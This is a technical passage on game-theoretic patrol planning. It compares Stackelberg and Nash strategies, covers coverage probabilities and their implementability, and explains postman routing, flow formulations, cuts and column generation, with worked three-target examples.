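| Defender's loss, Stackelberg | 2.00 | 1.89 |

With automatic protection, the defender prefers an attack on C, where it loses only 4 if the attack succeeds. Driving the loop on more than half the nights would push the attacker from C to B, so the defender stops at 50%. This is not a Nash strategy, because an attacker who expected it would strike only B or C, and the defender would then want to drive the loop every night. If the crew may skip C, the defender drives the loop on 6 nights in 11 and leaves C unchecked on one loop in thirty, which is just enough to keep the attacker willing to strike C. This strategy is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy.

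The difference in the table is small, but Korzhyk and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large. In their four-target example, the defender gets 9.5 from commitment and −2 in the Nash equilibrium. To see how often the two strategies differ, they generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. Each patrol protected a fixed set of two or three targets, and subsets of these sets were not permitted. Against a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as they added more permitted sets. Their payoffs and sets were random, though, whereas real route sets overlap in ways that depend on the road network.

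Required visits like Laan's also undermine the proof, because a defender with a quota at B cannot lower the coverage of B at will.

### Ties that the defender cannot break

The Stackelberg definition assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. The usual justification is that the defender can shift the probabilities slightly to make that target strictly best for the attacker, as the move from 5/11 to 0.46 did. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that this justification can fail when patrol paths are constrained.

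If, in the one-way version of the example with automatic protection, the attacker values B and C equally at 6 and capture carries no penalty, the attacker is always indifferent between them, because every patrol that protects one also protects the other. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker is assumed to attack C, and the defender's loss is 1.82. If the attacker chooses B instead, the loss is 2.73, and no change to the patrol can make the attacker prefer C.

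The problem is worse in Guo and colleagues' own example, where the Stackelberg strategy is also the wrong one to play. A single patrol can cover any one of four permitted sets of targets, and the defender's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium is −1/3. The defender can get at most −2/3 by playing close to the equilibrium strategy, but a quite different strategy guarantees almost −1/2. They propose choosing the strategy with the best outcome that the defender can induce, which they call the *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. It always exists, and computing it takes only polynomial additional work beyond computing ordinary Stackelberg equilibria.

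The choice of equilibrium concept matters most to a planner who uses the predicted loss to decide how many vehicles to buy, because an optimistic prediction would lead them to buy too few. If crews may skip checks, the defender can make any target that the patrol sometimes protects slightly more attractive to the attacker by occasionally skipping its check.

### Several attacks at once

The agreement between Stackelberg and Nash patrols also breaks down if the attacker strikes several targets at once, even when the patrol can protect any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give this game, with one patrol that protects one target and an attacker who strikes two:

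| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, protected / unprotected | 0 / −2 | −9 / −10 | 0 / −1 |
| Attacker's payoff, protected / unprotected | 5 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |

The attacker makes two attacks, one of which is always on target 1. An attack on target 2 does the defender great harm, and a patrol there hardly reduces it. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender cannot influence where the attacks go, so the patrol always protects target 1, where it reduces the defender's loss by 2. The attacker strikes targets 1 and 2, and the defender gets −10. With commitment, the defender splits the nights evenly between targets 1 and 2, which is enough to move the second attack to target 3, and the defender gets −2.

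With a single attack, both concepts put the patrol at target 1 every night. The random games gave similar results. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg strategy was often not a Nash strategy, whatever the other settings. A planner who faces coordinated attacks therefore needs to know whether the attackers are watching the patrols. In a zero-sum game the concepts agree, so the earlier answer for two attacks a night in the three-target example (71.4% of nights at A) holds under all three.

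Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game for planners who are unsure which concept to use. In this game, the attacker observes the patrol probabilities with some probability $p_{\text{obs}}$. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy for every value of $p_{\text{obs}}$, so the defender need not estimate $p_{\text{obs}}$. Otherwise, the defender's equilibrium strategy in the larger game may be neither a Stackelberg strategy nor a Nash strategy.

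### Existence when the attacker chooses from infinitely many actions

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Li and colleagues' patrolling game is not finite, because the attacker picks a vector of attack probabilities. They therefore prove that a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if one player's strategy set $X$ is finite (such as the feasible routes), the other's set $Y$ is a nonempty compact metric space (the attacker's options), and the payoff $u(x,y)$ is continuous in $y$ for each $x$.

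The idea is to approximate the infinite game by finite ones:

1. Pick a tolerance $\alpha$. Since $Y$ is compact and $X$ is finite, finitely many small balls cover $Y$, and within each ball no route's payoff changes by more than $\alpha$.
2. Replace every $y$ by the centre of a ball that contains it. The attacker now has finitely many options, so Nash's theorem supplies an equilibrium.
3. Put that equilibrium back into the original game. Payoffs are off by at most $\alpha$, so neither player can gain more than $2\alpha$ by deviating.
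4. Let $\alpha$ shrink to zero. The mixed strategies of both players form a compact set, so some subsequence of these near-equilibria converges. The expected payoff is continuous in the mixed strategies, and so the limit is an exact equilibrium.

Li and colleagues add that a fixed-point theorem which Irving Glicksberg published in 1952 would also do the job, with some extra work.

The patrolling game itself does not need this theorem. Suppose that the attacker draws the vector $q$ from a probability distribution $\mu$ over vectors. Against a route $R$, the expected loss is

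$$\int \sum_{i \notin R} q_i v_i \, d\mu(q) \;=\; \sum_{i \notin R} \bar q_i v_i, \qquad \bar q_i = \int q_i \, d\mu(q).$$

Only the average vector $\bar q$ matters. If attack probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one, the average also satisfies these conditions, so the attacker can play $\bar q$ directly. Since $\bar q$ is equivalent to a lottery over targets, the game is a finite matrix game with a row for each route and a column for each target, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

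Other limits on the attacker work in the same way, as long as the permitted vectors form a polytope (a region with flat sides and finitely many corners). Every vector in a polytope is an average of its corners, so the columns of the table are the corners. Take the planner who trusts last year's attack rates of 30% on A and 70% on B to within ten percentage points per target. The attacker's options have four corners:

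| Attack probabilities (A, B, C) | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the patrol is at A | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Loss if the patrol drives the loop | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A patrol at A with probability 0.625 holds the loss to 3.75 in the first two columns and below that in the others.

The game in Li and colleagues' experiments is even smaller. The attacker sets the attack probabilities indirectly, by choosing nine numbers $y_{mn}$ between 0 and 1, with $m$ and $n$ from 1 to 3. Each attack probability is a fixed estimate plus a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weight on $y_{mn}$ at target $i$ is a product $\xi_{i,m}\xi_{i,n}$ of two preference scores. The payoff is linear in the nine numbers, so the attacker needs to consider only the $2^9 = 512$ combinations in which each number is 0 or 1. But $y_{12}$ and $y_{21}$ have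 the same weight at every target, so they act as one number, as do the other two such pairs. The weights on $y_{11}$, $y_{22}$ and $y_{33}$ are squares, so raising these numbers can only add to the value the patrol protects, and an attacker who wants to minimise that value leaves them at zero. That leaves three numbers to set to 0 or 1, so the attacker needs only eight attack vectors, whether there are 20 targets or 50, and all the difficulty of the game is on the defender's side.

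The general theorem is useful if the payoff is nonlinear in the attacker's variable. Suppose that an attacker divides effort among targets with diminishing returns, so that a share $q_i$ of the effort at an unprotected target causes a loss of $v_i\sqrt{q_i}$. If the patrol is at A and $v_B = 6$, tossing a coin between all effort at A and all effort at B causes an expected loss of 3, while splitting the effort evenly causes a loss of 6 × √0.5 = 4.24. The coin toss and the even split are not equivalent, so a table with one column per target gives the wrong game.

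Even then, the shape of the payoff may simplify the game. With diminishing returns everywhere, as in this example, the average of a lottery over vectors gives the attacker at least as high a payoff against every route as the lottery itself, so the attacker never needs to randomise over vectors. With increasing returns, lotteries over the corners do at least as well as anything else, and the game can again be written as a finite table. The attacker may need a lottery over interior vectors only if the payoff has neither shape.

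The theorem of Li and colleagues is also restrictive because it requires continuity. They test a delivery game in which an opponent changes customers' demands. When a demand rises just above what is left in the vehicle, the driver must make another trip to the depot, and the distance jumps, which the theorem does not cover. A patrolling model would have the same problem if, say, an attack succeeded only above some threshold of effort.

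### No concept is easier to compute

In general two-player games, ease of computation would be a good reason to choose a Stackelberg equilibrium over a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer notes that there is no known fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium, whereas one can find a Stackelberg strategy by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions, like the target-by-target search in the reserve example.

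For security games, Xu proves that the difference disappears. Fix the family of target sets that the defender can protect, such as the sets that feasible routes can visit, and allow any payoffs in which protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Consider four tasks:

- finding the set with the greatest total value, for any nonnegative values;
- solving the zero-sum game;
- finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium;
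- finding the Nash equilibrium that is best, or worst, for the defender.

If any one of these tasks has a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm, then all of them do. As expected, a fast way to find the best set yields equilibria, because that set is the defender's best response. More surprisingly, a program that solves zero-sum games quickly for all payoffs could also find the best set quickly. When the routing constraint is a distance limit, finding the best set is the orienteering problem, which is NP-hard, so choosing a different one of the three concepts does not avoid the difficulty.

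The equivalence applies to the whole range of payoffs, but individual games can be easier to solve. In Xu's example, a street connects every pair of junctions, all streets are worth the same, and each guard at a junction protects all the streets that meet there. Placing the guards at random junctions is optimal by symmetry, although finding the best placement against arbitrary attack probabilities is NP-hard.

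Xu's framework also leaves out attackers who strike several targets and attackers who choose a path through a network. Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues study the second kind in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, where the defender places checkpoints on roads and the attacker must reach a target without meeting one. Their game is zero-sum, so the defender's optimal strategy is still both a Nash and a Stackelberg strategy. But the number of possible attack paths multiplies with the size of the network, and computing a best response becomes hard for both players.

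## Working with coverage probabilities instead of routes

In all three equilibrium concepts, the defender chooses a probability for every feasible route, and there are often too many routes to list. A common shortcut is to choose one coverage probability per target instead. This makes the game much smaller, but there may be no mix of feasible routes that produces those probabilities.

### Why the payoffs depend only on coverage

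If the defender drives route $r$ with probability $x_r$, target $j$ has coverage $c_j = \sum_{r \ni j} x_r$. With the four payoffs per target introduced earlier, an attack on $j$ gives the defender

$$\sum_{r \ni j} x_r R^d_j + \sum_{r \not\ni j} x_r P^d_j \;=\; c_j R^d_j + (1-c_j) P^d_j,$$

since the route probabilities sum to 1. The same step works for the attacker's payoff. As Hochbaum and colleagues point out, a mixture of routes always determines the coverage, but a given coverage vector need not come from any mixture of routes.

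Several mixtures of routes can also give the same coverage. A patrol that drives the B–C loop on half the nights and stays at base on the others covers B and C with probability 1/2 each. So does a patrol that tosses a coin each night to decide whether to visit only B or only C. An attacker who strikes one target does equally well against either patrol. But if the attacker gains only when attacks on B and C succeed on the same night, coverage alone doesn't determine the payoff, because the attacker succeeds half the time against the loop patrol and never against the coin-toss patrol. Iwashita and colleagues mention another exception, in which a checkpoint on a city road protects a target indirectly by blocking some of the many paths to it, so the target's coverage is hard to define.

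In the zero-sum case, the small problem is to minimise $L$ subject to $v_j(1-c_j) \le L$ and $0 \le c_j \le 1$ for every target $j$, and to a limit on the sum of the $c_j$, which is the only constraint that reflects the road map.

### Coverage that no mixture of routes can produce

In the three-target example, the longest list of targets on one feasible tour is B and C. A planner might therefore assume that the patrol protects any two targets a night, so that the coverage probabilities sum to 2. The best coverage makes all three targets equally good to attack:

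$$L = \frac{3-2}{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{60}{31} \approx 1.94, \qquad (c_A, c_B, c_C) \approx (0.806,\ 0.677,\ 0.516).$$

No patrol can achieve these coverage probabilities. A route that visits A visits nothing else, so $c_A + c_B$ cannot exceed 1, but here it is 1.48. The true value of the game is still 3.75, almost twice the value the shortcut gives.

Using a more accurate limit on the sum of the coverage probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The optimal patrol protects 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 2 = 1.375 targets on an average night. With 1.375 as the limit, the predicted loss is 3.15, and $c_A + c_B$ is still 1.16. The loss also depends on which targets fit on the same route. If the distance limit were 13 instead of 10, every pair of targets would fit, and the predicted loss of 1.94 would be exact. The patrol would visit A and B on 48.4% of nights, A and C on 32.3%,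 and B and C on 19.4%.

Coverage probabilities are *implementable* if some mixture of feasible routes produces them. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes software that plans ranger patrols against poachers. The first version chose coverage for each grid cell separately, so its plans could be impossible to implement. In the paper's illustration, an area has four cells, with the base camp in one, and each of three routes protects the camp's cell and one other. The camp's cell must then have at least as much coverage as the other three combined, and the planned coverage broke this rule.

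*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives an example with identical patrols and no distances. Six targets form two triangles, and each of three patrols can guard the two targets at the ends of one side. If each of the six sides gets a patrol with probability 1/2, every target appears to have coverage 1. But three patrols can protect at most five targets, because one of the triangles gets at most one patrol, which leaves a corner open.

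### The two-phase postman method

Hochbaum and colleagues knew that their coverage probabilities might not be implementable. They considered column generation, which adds routes to the game as they become useful, but worried that it might need too many routes, so they split the problem in two.

In Phase 1, the planner ignores geography. If each of $k$ trucks can check $b$ street blocks per shift, the coverage probabilities of all blocks must sum to $kb$. The planner then finds the Stackelberg coverage by the same target-by-target search as in the reserve example, with one linear program per block.

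Phase 2 turns the coverage into routes for a single day. The planner draws blocks at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their phase 1 coverage, until the trucks can no longer service the drawn set within their shift. To check this, the planner needs a short set of tours that covers a given set of blocks, which is the *rural postman problem* for $k$ vehicles. It is NP-hard, so Hochbaum and colleagues use an approximation:

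1. The drawn blocks usually form several separate clusters. Link the clusters by the cheapest set of shortest paths that connects them all.
2. A closed tour leaves each junction as often as it enters it, so junctions where an odd number of these streets meet are a problem. Pair up the odd junctions and join each pair by a shortest path, choosing the pairs so that the total added length is smallest.
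3. The streets now form a single closed tour through the depot.
4. Cut the tour into $k$ stretches and give each truck one stretch, plus the drive from the depot and back.

The single tour from step 3 is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest possible tour. The blocks and links from step 1 are together no longer than the shortest tour, since that tour must also contain every block and connect every cluster. The paths added in step 2 are together at most half as long as the shortest tour. The odd junctions divide that tour into sections, and if these are numbered in order, the odd-numbered sections give one way to pair the junctions and the even-numbered sections give another. The shorter of these two pairings is at most half the length of the tour.

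Now let $T$ be the length of the single tour and $\ell$ the distance from the depot to the farthest point on a drawn block. The middle trucks each take a stretch of length $(T-2\ell)/k$. The first and last trucks take a stretch that is longer by $\ell$, because one end of it is already at the depot. No truck then drives more than

$$\frac{T + 2(k-1)\ell}{k}.$$

If three trucks split a 30 km tour whose farthest point is 5 km away, the stretches are 11.7, 6.7 and 11.7 km long, and no truck drives more than 16.7 km. If a cut falls on a street that was not drawn, the truck turns back at the last drawn block before the cut, and the next truck starts at the first drawn block after it.

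Let $S$ be the length of the longest tour in the best possible plan. The $k$ tours of that plan, driven one after another, cover every drawn block, so the best single tour has length at most $kS$, and $T \le 1.5\,kS$. Some truck must also reach the farthest point and return, so $S \ge 2\ell$. Together these bounds give a longest tour of at most $(2.5 - 1/k)\,S$, which is 1.5 times the best for one truck and twice the best for two.

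This guarantee applies to driving distance, not to the outcome of the game. When the shift length is fixed, the algorithm never sends out a truck that cannot return in time. But it may reject a set of blocks that the trucks could have covered, so the patrol checks fewer streets than it could.

### The Santiago test

Hochbaum and colleagues tested the method on their Santiago network, where thieves strike junctions and police patrol streets. A patrolled street protects the junctions at both ends. With a budget of 15 streets, phase 1 left 110 of the 119 junctions equally attractive to the thief. They then simulated 100 days. Each day, the thief struck a random junction from those that were most attractive in phase 1, while the police drew streets and routed their vehicles. The score was the sum of the defender's rewards and penalties over the 100 days, averaged over 10 runs.

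They compared four combinations. The police drew streets either with the phase 1 probabilities or with equal probabilities, and routed the vehicles either with the postman algorithm or with a simple rule that sends each vehicle to the nearest drawn street not yet checked until it has to return. They varied the number of vehicles and the driving range.

The phase 1 probabilities did better than equal probabilities. The postman algorithm worked well with one vehicle, but with several vehicles it did not improve on the nearest-street rule. Hochbaum and colleagues attribute this to Santiago's flat geometry, where a simple rule already does well, and concede that the city was a poor test case for their algorithm. They also leave open how much the defender loses by splitting the game into two phases.

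The three-target example suggests that the loss can be large. Phase 1 gives coverage of 0.806, 0.677 and 0.516 for A, B and C, and phase 2 draws targets using these values as weights. If the patrol draws A first, nothing else fits. If it draws B or C first, it adds the other one unless A comes up next, in which case it stops. The patrol therefore covers A on only 40.3% of nights, and an attacker who knows this expects a payoff of 5.97 from attacking A.

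| How the defender chooses the patrol | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss as scored in Santiago | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases | 40.3%, 45.7%, 39.0% | 3.89 | 5.97 |
| Draw targets with equal chances | 33.3%, 50%, 50% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coin toss between {A} and {B,C} | 50%, 50%, 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Equilibrium | 62.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The two-phase patrol beats equal chances, as it did in Santiago, but it is worse than a coin toss between the two maximal routes. The Santiago scoring does not reveal this because its simulated attacker follows the phase 1 prediction that all three targets are equally attractive. The attacks are therefore spread evenly, and the average loss is 3.89. A real attacker would count patrols and notice that A gets too few. The Santiago result is therefore good evidence that the phase 1 probabilities beat equal ones against the simulated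 thief, but weak evidence about a thief who responds to the actual patrols.

Drawing targets in proportion to their coverage adds a separate error, even when the routing constraints cause none. With the distance limit of 13, any two targets fit on a route, but two proportional draws put A on the patrol only 75% of the time instead of 80.6%, which raises the loss from 1.94 to 2.50.

### Patrols as flows through time

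Replacing routes with coverage probabilities is exact in some games, and one way to make it exact is to let the variables describe movement. *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019) studies a guard and an intruder who walk around a building. The model has a copy of every location for each time step, with an arc from each copy to every location the guard can reach by the next step, including the same one. A patrol route is a path through this *time-expanded network*.

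A randomised patrol is then a flow of one unit from the start of the shift to the end. The flow on an arc is the probability that the guard makes that move at that moment. The only other constraint is that the flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out. The guard can implement any such flow by choosing each move at random, in proportion to the flow on the arcs that leave the current node. A 10 × 10 grid over 100 time steps needs about 10,000 nodes but has far too many possible walks to list.

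At each step, the guard earns a reward that depends on how visible the intruder is, and these rewards add up over time. Against a fixed flow, the intruder's best response is a shortest path through the same network. Kira and colleagues replace this shortest-path problem with its dual (an equivalent linear program that finds the greatest lower bound on the path's length). This turns the equilibrium problem into a single linear program whose size is proportional to that of the network.

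They solved it for grids of up to 10 × 10 and compared the optimal patrol with a random walk. The random walk fell further behind as they added obstacles, although earlier work often treats random walks as nearly optimal. The method assumes that the intruder knows the probabilities but cannot see the guard. An intruder who sees the guard at each step can reroute. The equilibrium problem then contains products of unknowns, and Kira and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale well.

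The three-target example fits this form too. The network has the four locations at times 0 to 10, and the coverage of a target is the total flow that arrives there. The linear program gives the correct loss of 3.75 because no tour of 10 units can reach the same target twice. With a limit of 13, the tour O–B–C–B–O fits, and the flow counts both arrivals at B. The program then gives a loss of 1.62 instead of the true 1.94, because a second visit adds no protection. A network that also recorded which targets the patrol had visited would be exact, but it would double in size with each additional target.

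Kira and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their game counts the payoff at each moment separately. The difficulty is also absent when the attacker picks a target and a time, and only a patrol there at that time can protect the target. Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues (2017), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games*, solve such a game for several patrols that guard targets moving along a line, as boats might guard ferries on a fixed route. Each patrol has a top speed and protects every target within a fixed radius.

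When the ranges of several patrols overlap, adding up their coverage counts some targets twice. Behnezhad and colleagues avoid this by tracking the gaps in coverage. They sort the patrols by position, so each unprotected target lies in exactly one gap, either between two neighbouring patrols or beyond the last one. For each moment, they build a graph whose paths represent the possible arrangements of patrols and whose edges represent gaps. A flow through this graph gives the probability that each target is unprotected.

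The patrols must also be able to get from one moment's arrangement to the next. Identical patrols on a line never need to cross, because two that meet can swap the rest of their paths. So it is enough to require, for the $i$-th patrol along the line and any stretch of it, that the probability that the patrol is in that stretch now is at most the probability that it is somewhere reachable from that stretch one step later. The running time grows only slowly with the number of possible positions, because the method groups positions that protect the same targets and allow the same moves.

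Behnezhad and colleagues have no such algorithm for patrols in a plane, where points, unlike those on a line, have no natural left-to-right order. They also note that the problem on a line becomes NP-hard if the patrols have limited acceleration.

### Perfect formulations

Some sets of patrols have a complete description in terms of coverage. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, in *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*, call a list of linear inequalities a *perfect formulation* if the coverage vectors that satisfy it are exactly the implementable ones. If the crew may skip stops, the three-target example has one:

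$$c_A + c_B \le 1, \qquad c_A + c_C \le 1, \qquad c_A, c_B, c_C \ge 0.$$

With these inequalities in place of the limit on the sum, the small problem gives 3.75 directly.

In the simplest general case, each patrol unit guards one target all night, so there is no routing. The planner can make a table with a row for each unit, a column for each target and, in each cell, the probability that the unit guards the target. If no row or column sums to more than 1, the table is a mixture of ordinary assignments by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which Korzhyk and his co-authors use to recover the mixture quickly. When each unit guards two targets, a fast algorithm still exists if all the units are identical, but if different units can guard different pairs, the problem is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. With three targets per unit, it is NP-hard even when the units are identical.

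Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues give a perfect formulation for identical units that each guard one target or two neighbouring ones. It contains the *blossom inequalities* that Jack Edmonds published in 1965. In any group with an odd number of targets, separate pairs always leave at least one target over, so the expected number of pairs within a group of three is at most 1. In the example with two triangles, the probabilities on each triangle's sides added up to 1.5, which violates this inequality. There are exponentially many of these inequalities, but a fast algorithm can find one that a given solution violates, so the solver need not list them all.

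Once the planner has the optimal coverage, a separate step recovers the patrols. By Carathéodory's theorem, the defender needs at most one more pure strategy than there are targets. In the tests that Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tabulate, which used random payoffs and two to eight possible attacker types, this step took at most 0.15 seconds. In one game, the defender protects a set of links that keeps up to 40 places connected. The fastest coverage formulation solved 80% of these games within 20 seconds and all of them within 17 minutes. Branch-and-price, the standard method that works with whole strategies, needed over an hour to solve 80% and left a tenth unsolved after three hours, although it was competitive on small games.

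These results are of little direct use for patrol routes with a distance limit. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues warn against applying the method when finding the defender's best action is NP-hard, because an efficient perfect formulation is then unlikely to exist. The same group met this obstacle in a game where each target has its own protection cost and the defender has a fixed budget, so *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (2024) goes back to whole strategies. Requiring the defender to stay within the budget only on average can underestimate the loss. If protecting A costs 8, B and C cost 5 each, and the budget is 10, the affordable sets are the same as in the three-target example. Enforcing the budget only on average would then give a predicted loss of 2.77 instead of 3.75.

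### Checking coverage and cutting it off

Without a complete list of inequalities, the planner can generate them as needed. The method starts with the optimistic coverage and asks whether any mixture of routes produces it. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues recover their patrols with a linear program that also answers this question:

$$\min \sum_j \gamma_j + \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{r \ni j} x_r + \gamma_j = c_j \ \text{ for all } j, \qquad \sum_r x_r + \eta = 1,$$

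with all variables nonnegative. Here $\gamma_j$ is the part of the desired coverage that the routes fail to supply at target $j$, and $\eta$ is the probability that no route uses. The minimum is zero exactly when the coverage is implementable.

If the minimum is positive, the solution also shows why. The dual of this program assigns a weight $\alpha_j$ to each target and a number $\beta$ such that $\sum_{j \in r} \alpha_j + \beta \le 0$ for every feasible route. Averaging over routes gives

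$$\sum_j \alpha_j c_j \le -\beta$$

for every implementable coverage vector. By linear programming duality, the minimum equals $\sum_j \alpha_j c_j + \beta$, so a positive minimum means that the proposed coverage breaks this inequality. The planner adds the inequality, called a *cut*, to the small problem and solves it again.

In the three-target example, the first check has a minimum of 0.484, with weights of 1 on A and B, 0 on C, and $\beta = -1$, which gives the cut $c_A + c_B \le 1$. With this cut added, the small problem gives the correct loss of 3.75, with coverage of 0.625 at A and 0.375 at B, but C can have any coverage from 0.0625 to 1. If the solver returns 1 for C, the next check gives the cut $c_A + c_C \le 1$, and the solution after that is implementable. The planner must treat the total coverage of 2 as an upper limit, because an equality combined with the two cuts would force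 the patrol onto the B–C loop every night.

The planner should not stop early and use the mixture from a failed check. In the first check above, one of the best mixtures goes to A on 48.4% of nights and drives the loop on the rest, and its worst loss is 5.16. The program counts a missing percentage point at C as heavily as one at A, although A is worth more than twice as much. The losses from the small problem are still useful before the process ends, because each one is a lower bound on the true loss as long as the limit on the sum is at least the largest number of targets on any route.

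Each check has to consider all feasible routes, which for given weights is the orienteering problem again, with $\alpha_j$ as the prize at target $j$. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the planner may as well generate routes for the game itself. Cuts are more helpful when the attacker's behaviour is complicated. In *Scaling-Up Security Games with Boundedly Rational Adversaries*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that branch-and-price could not handle large games with attackers who make mistakes, because the defender's problem is then non-convex and can have several local optima. Their algorithm, BLADE, works on the coverage probabilities and adds cuts. The later version of PAWS also uses cuts, and generates its ranger routes by column generation.

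## Generating routes to compute an exact equilibrium

A linear program gives the defender's route probabilities. It has one variable for each feasible route, which is far too many to write out in a large game, but a solver can find the exact solution using only a few of them.

### The linear program and its dual

Let $x_r$ be the probability of driving route $r$. In the zero-sum game with expected loss, the defender solves

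$$\min_{x,\,L}\ L \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i\Bigl(1-\sum_{r \ni i} x_r\Bigr) \le L \ \text{ for every target } i, \qquad \sum_r x_r = 1, \qquad x_r \ge 0.$$

Each constraint keeps the expected loss from an attack on one target at or below $L$.

To see how low $L$ can go, multiply each target's constraint by a weight $q_i \ge 0$, with weights that sum to 1, and add up the results:

$$L \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i v_i \;-\; \sum_r x_r \sum_{i \in r} q_i v_i.$$

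The last term is an average over routes, so it is at most $w$, the largest value of $\sum_{i \in r} q_i v_i$ on any feasible route. The dual program looks for the weights that give the best lower bound:

$$\max_{q,\,w}\ \sum_i q_i v_i - w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in r} q_i v_i \le w \ \text{ for every feasible route } r, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1, \qquad q_i \ge 0.$$

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they are attack probabilities. The objective is the value under attack minus the most any route can protect, which is the loss the attacker can guarantee with these probabilities. The dual is therefore the attacker's problem. The two programs have the same optimal value by linear programming duality, which proves von Neumann's theorem for this game. In the three-target example, the value under attack is 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5, either route protects 3.75, and the loss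 is the remaining 3.75.

Solvers report the dual variables along with the solution, so the planner gets the equilibrium attack probabilities without further computation. These probabilities also show where extra protection helps most. If a lock or a camera cuts the loss from any attack on target $i$ by a small amount $\delta$, whether or not a patrol is there, the defender's equilibrium loss falls by $q_i\delta$, which is $0.625\,\delta$ at B and $0.375\,\delta$ at A. The camera should go to B, although A is worth more, because the patrol already spends most of its nights at A.

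### Why a few routes are enough

With $n$ targets, the program has $n+1$ constraints. A linear program always has an optimal solution in which the number of nonzero variables, including the slack in each constraint, is at most the number of constraints. One of these variables is $L$, so the defender needs at most $n$ routes. Each target that the attacker strictly avoids has slack in its constraint, which reduces this limit by one. The defender therefore needs no more routes than there are targets tied as the attacker's best choice. In the example, A and B are tied and C has slack, and the defender uses two routes.

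Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016), in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems*, trace the bound of $n$ routes to work by Shapley and Snow in 1950. A planner with fifty targets therefore needs at most fifty of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible routes, but finding the right ones is difficult.

### Adding routes one at a time

Column generation finds them with the attack probabilities as a guide:

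1. Solve the linear program with a few routes and ignore all others.
2. Read off the attack probabilities $q$ and the number $w$, which is now the most that any listed route protects against $q$.
3. Search all feasible routes for the one with the largest $\sum_{i \in r} q_i v_i$.
4. If that route protects more than $w$, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Step 3, which optimisers call *pricing*, is the orienteering problem again. By Xu's equivalence result, no other exact method can avoid its difficulty in general. But each search handles only one fixed attack vector, and the game stays small.

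Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Security Games with Information Leakage* why the stopping rule is correct. When no feasible route protects more than $w$, the attack probabilities satisfy the dual constraints for all routes, including those not yet generated. The current mixture and attack probabilities are then optimal in the full game. Each round adds a new route, so the procedure must end. It isn't guaranteed to end in a reasonable number of rounds, but Xu and colleagues note that it usually does, because optimal mixtures contain so few routes.

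Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the true loss. The loss from the small program is an upper bound because the defender can use the current mixture of routes. The value under attack minus the prize from step 3 is a lower bound because the attacker can use the current $q$. The difference between the bounds is the best route's prize minus $w$.

In the three-target example, suppose the list starts with only the route {A}. The attacker strikes B, and the upper bound is 6. The best route against this attack is the B–C loop, which protects all 6, so the lower bound is 0. Once the loop is added to the list, the program gives an upper bound of 3.75 and attack probabilities of 0.375 on A and 0.625 on B. The expected loss from this attack without a patrol is 7.5, and no route prevents more than 3.75 of it. The lower bound is therefore also 3.75, and the procedure stops after two rounds.

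This run was lucky in one respect. In the first round, nobody attacks C, so the trip to B alone has the same prize as the loop. A route search that always returned the shorter tour would take twice as many rounds:

| Round | Routes on the list | Upper bound | Attack probabilities (A, B, C) | Route found | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | 6 | 0, 1, 0 | {B} | 0 |
| 2 | {A}, {B} | 4 | 0, 0, 1 | {C} | 0 |
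| 3 | {A}, {B}, {C} | 3.87 | 0.19, 0.32, 0.48 | {B,C} | 1.94 |
| 4 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {B,C} | 3.75 | 0.375, 0.625, 0 | none better | 3.75 |

The remedy is to fill each route with any other targets that fit before adding it to the list, even if their current prize is zero.

The planner may also stop early. If the bounds are 3.87 and 3.70, the current mixture loses at most 0.17 more than the best possible one, and the error in the target values is probably larger than that.

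### Several vehicles and leaked information

With several vehicles, a column is a set of routes, one for each vehicle, and each added vehicle multiplies the number of possible sets. Basilico and colleagues study police cars that wait at fixed posts until an alarm signals an attack without identifying the target. Each car then drives a route that reaches its targets before the attacker can finish. The method first lists the possible routes for each car, then generates joint plans one at a time. Each new plan is the combination of routes that protects the most value against the current attack probabilities, counting a target reached by two cars only once. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and Basilico and colleagues solve it as an integer program.

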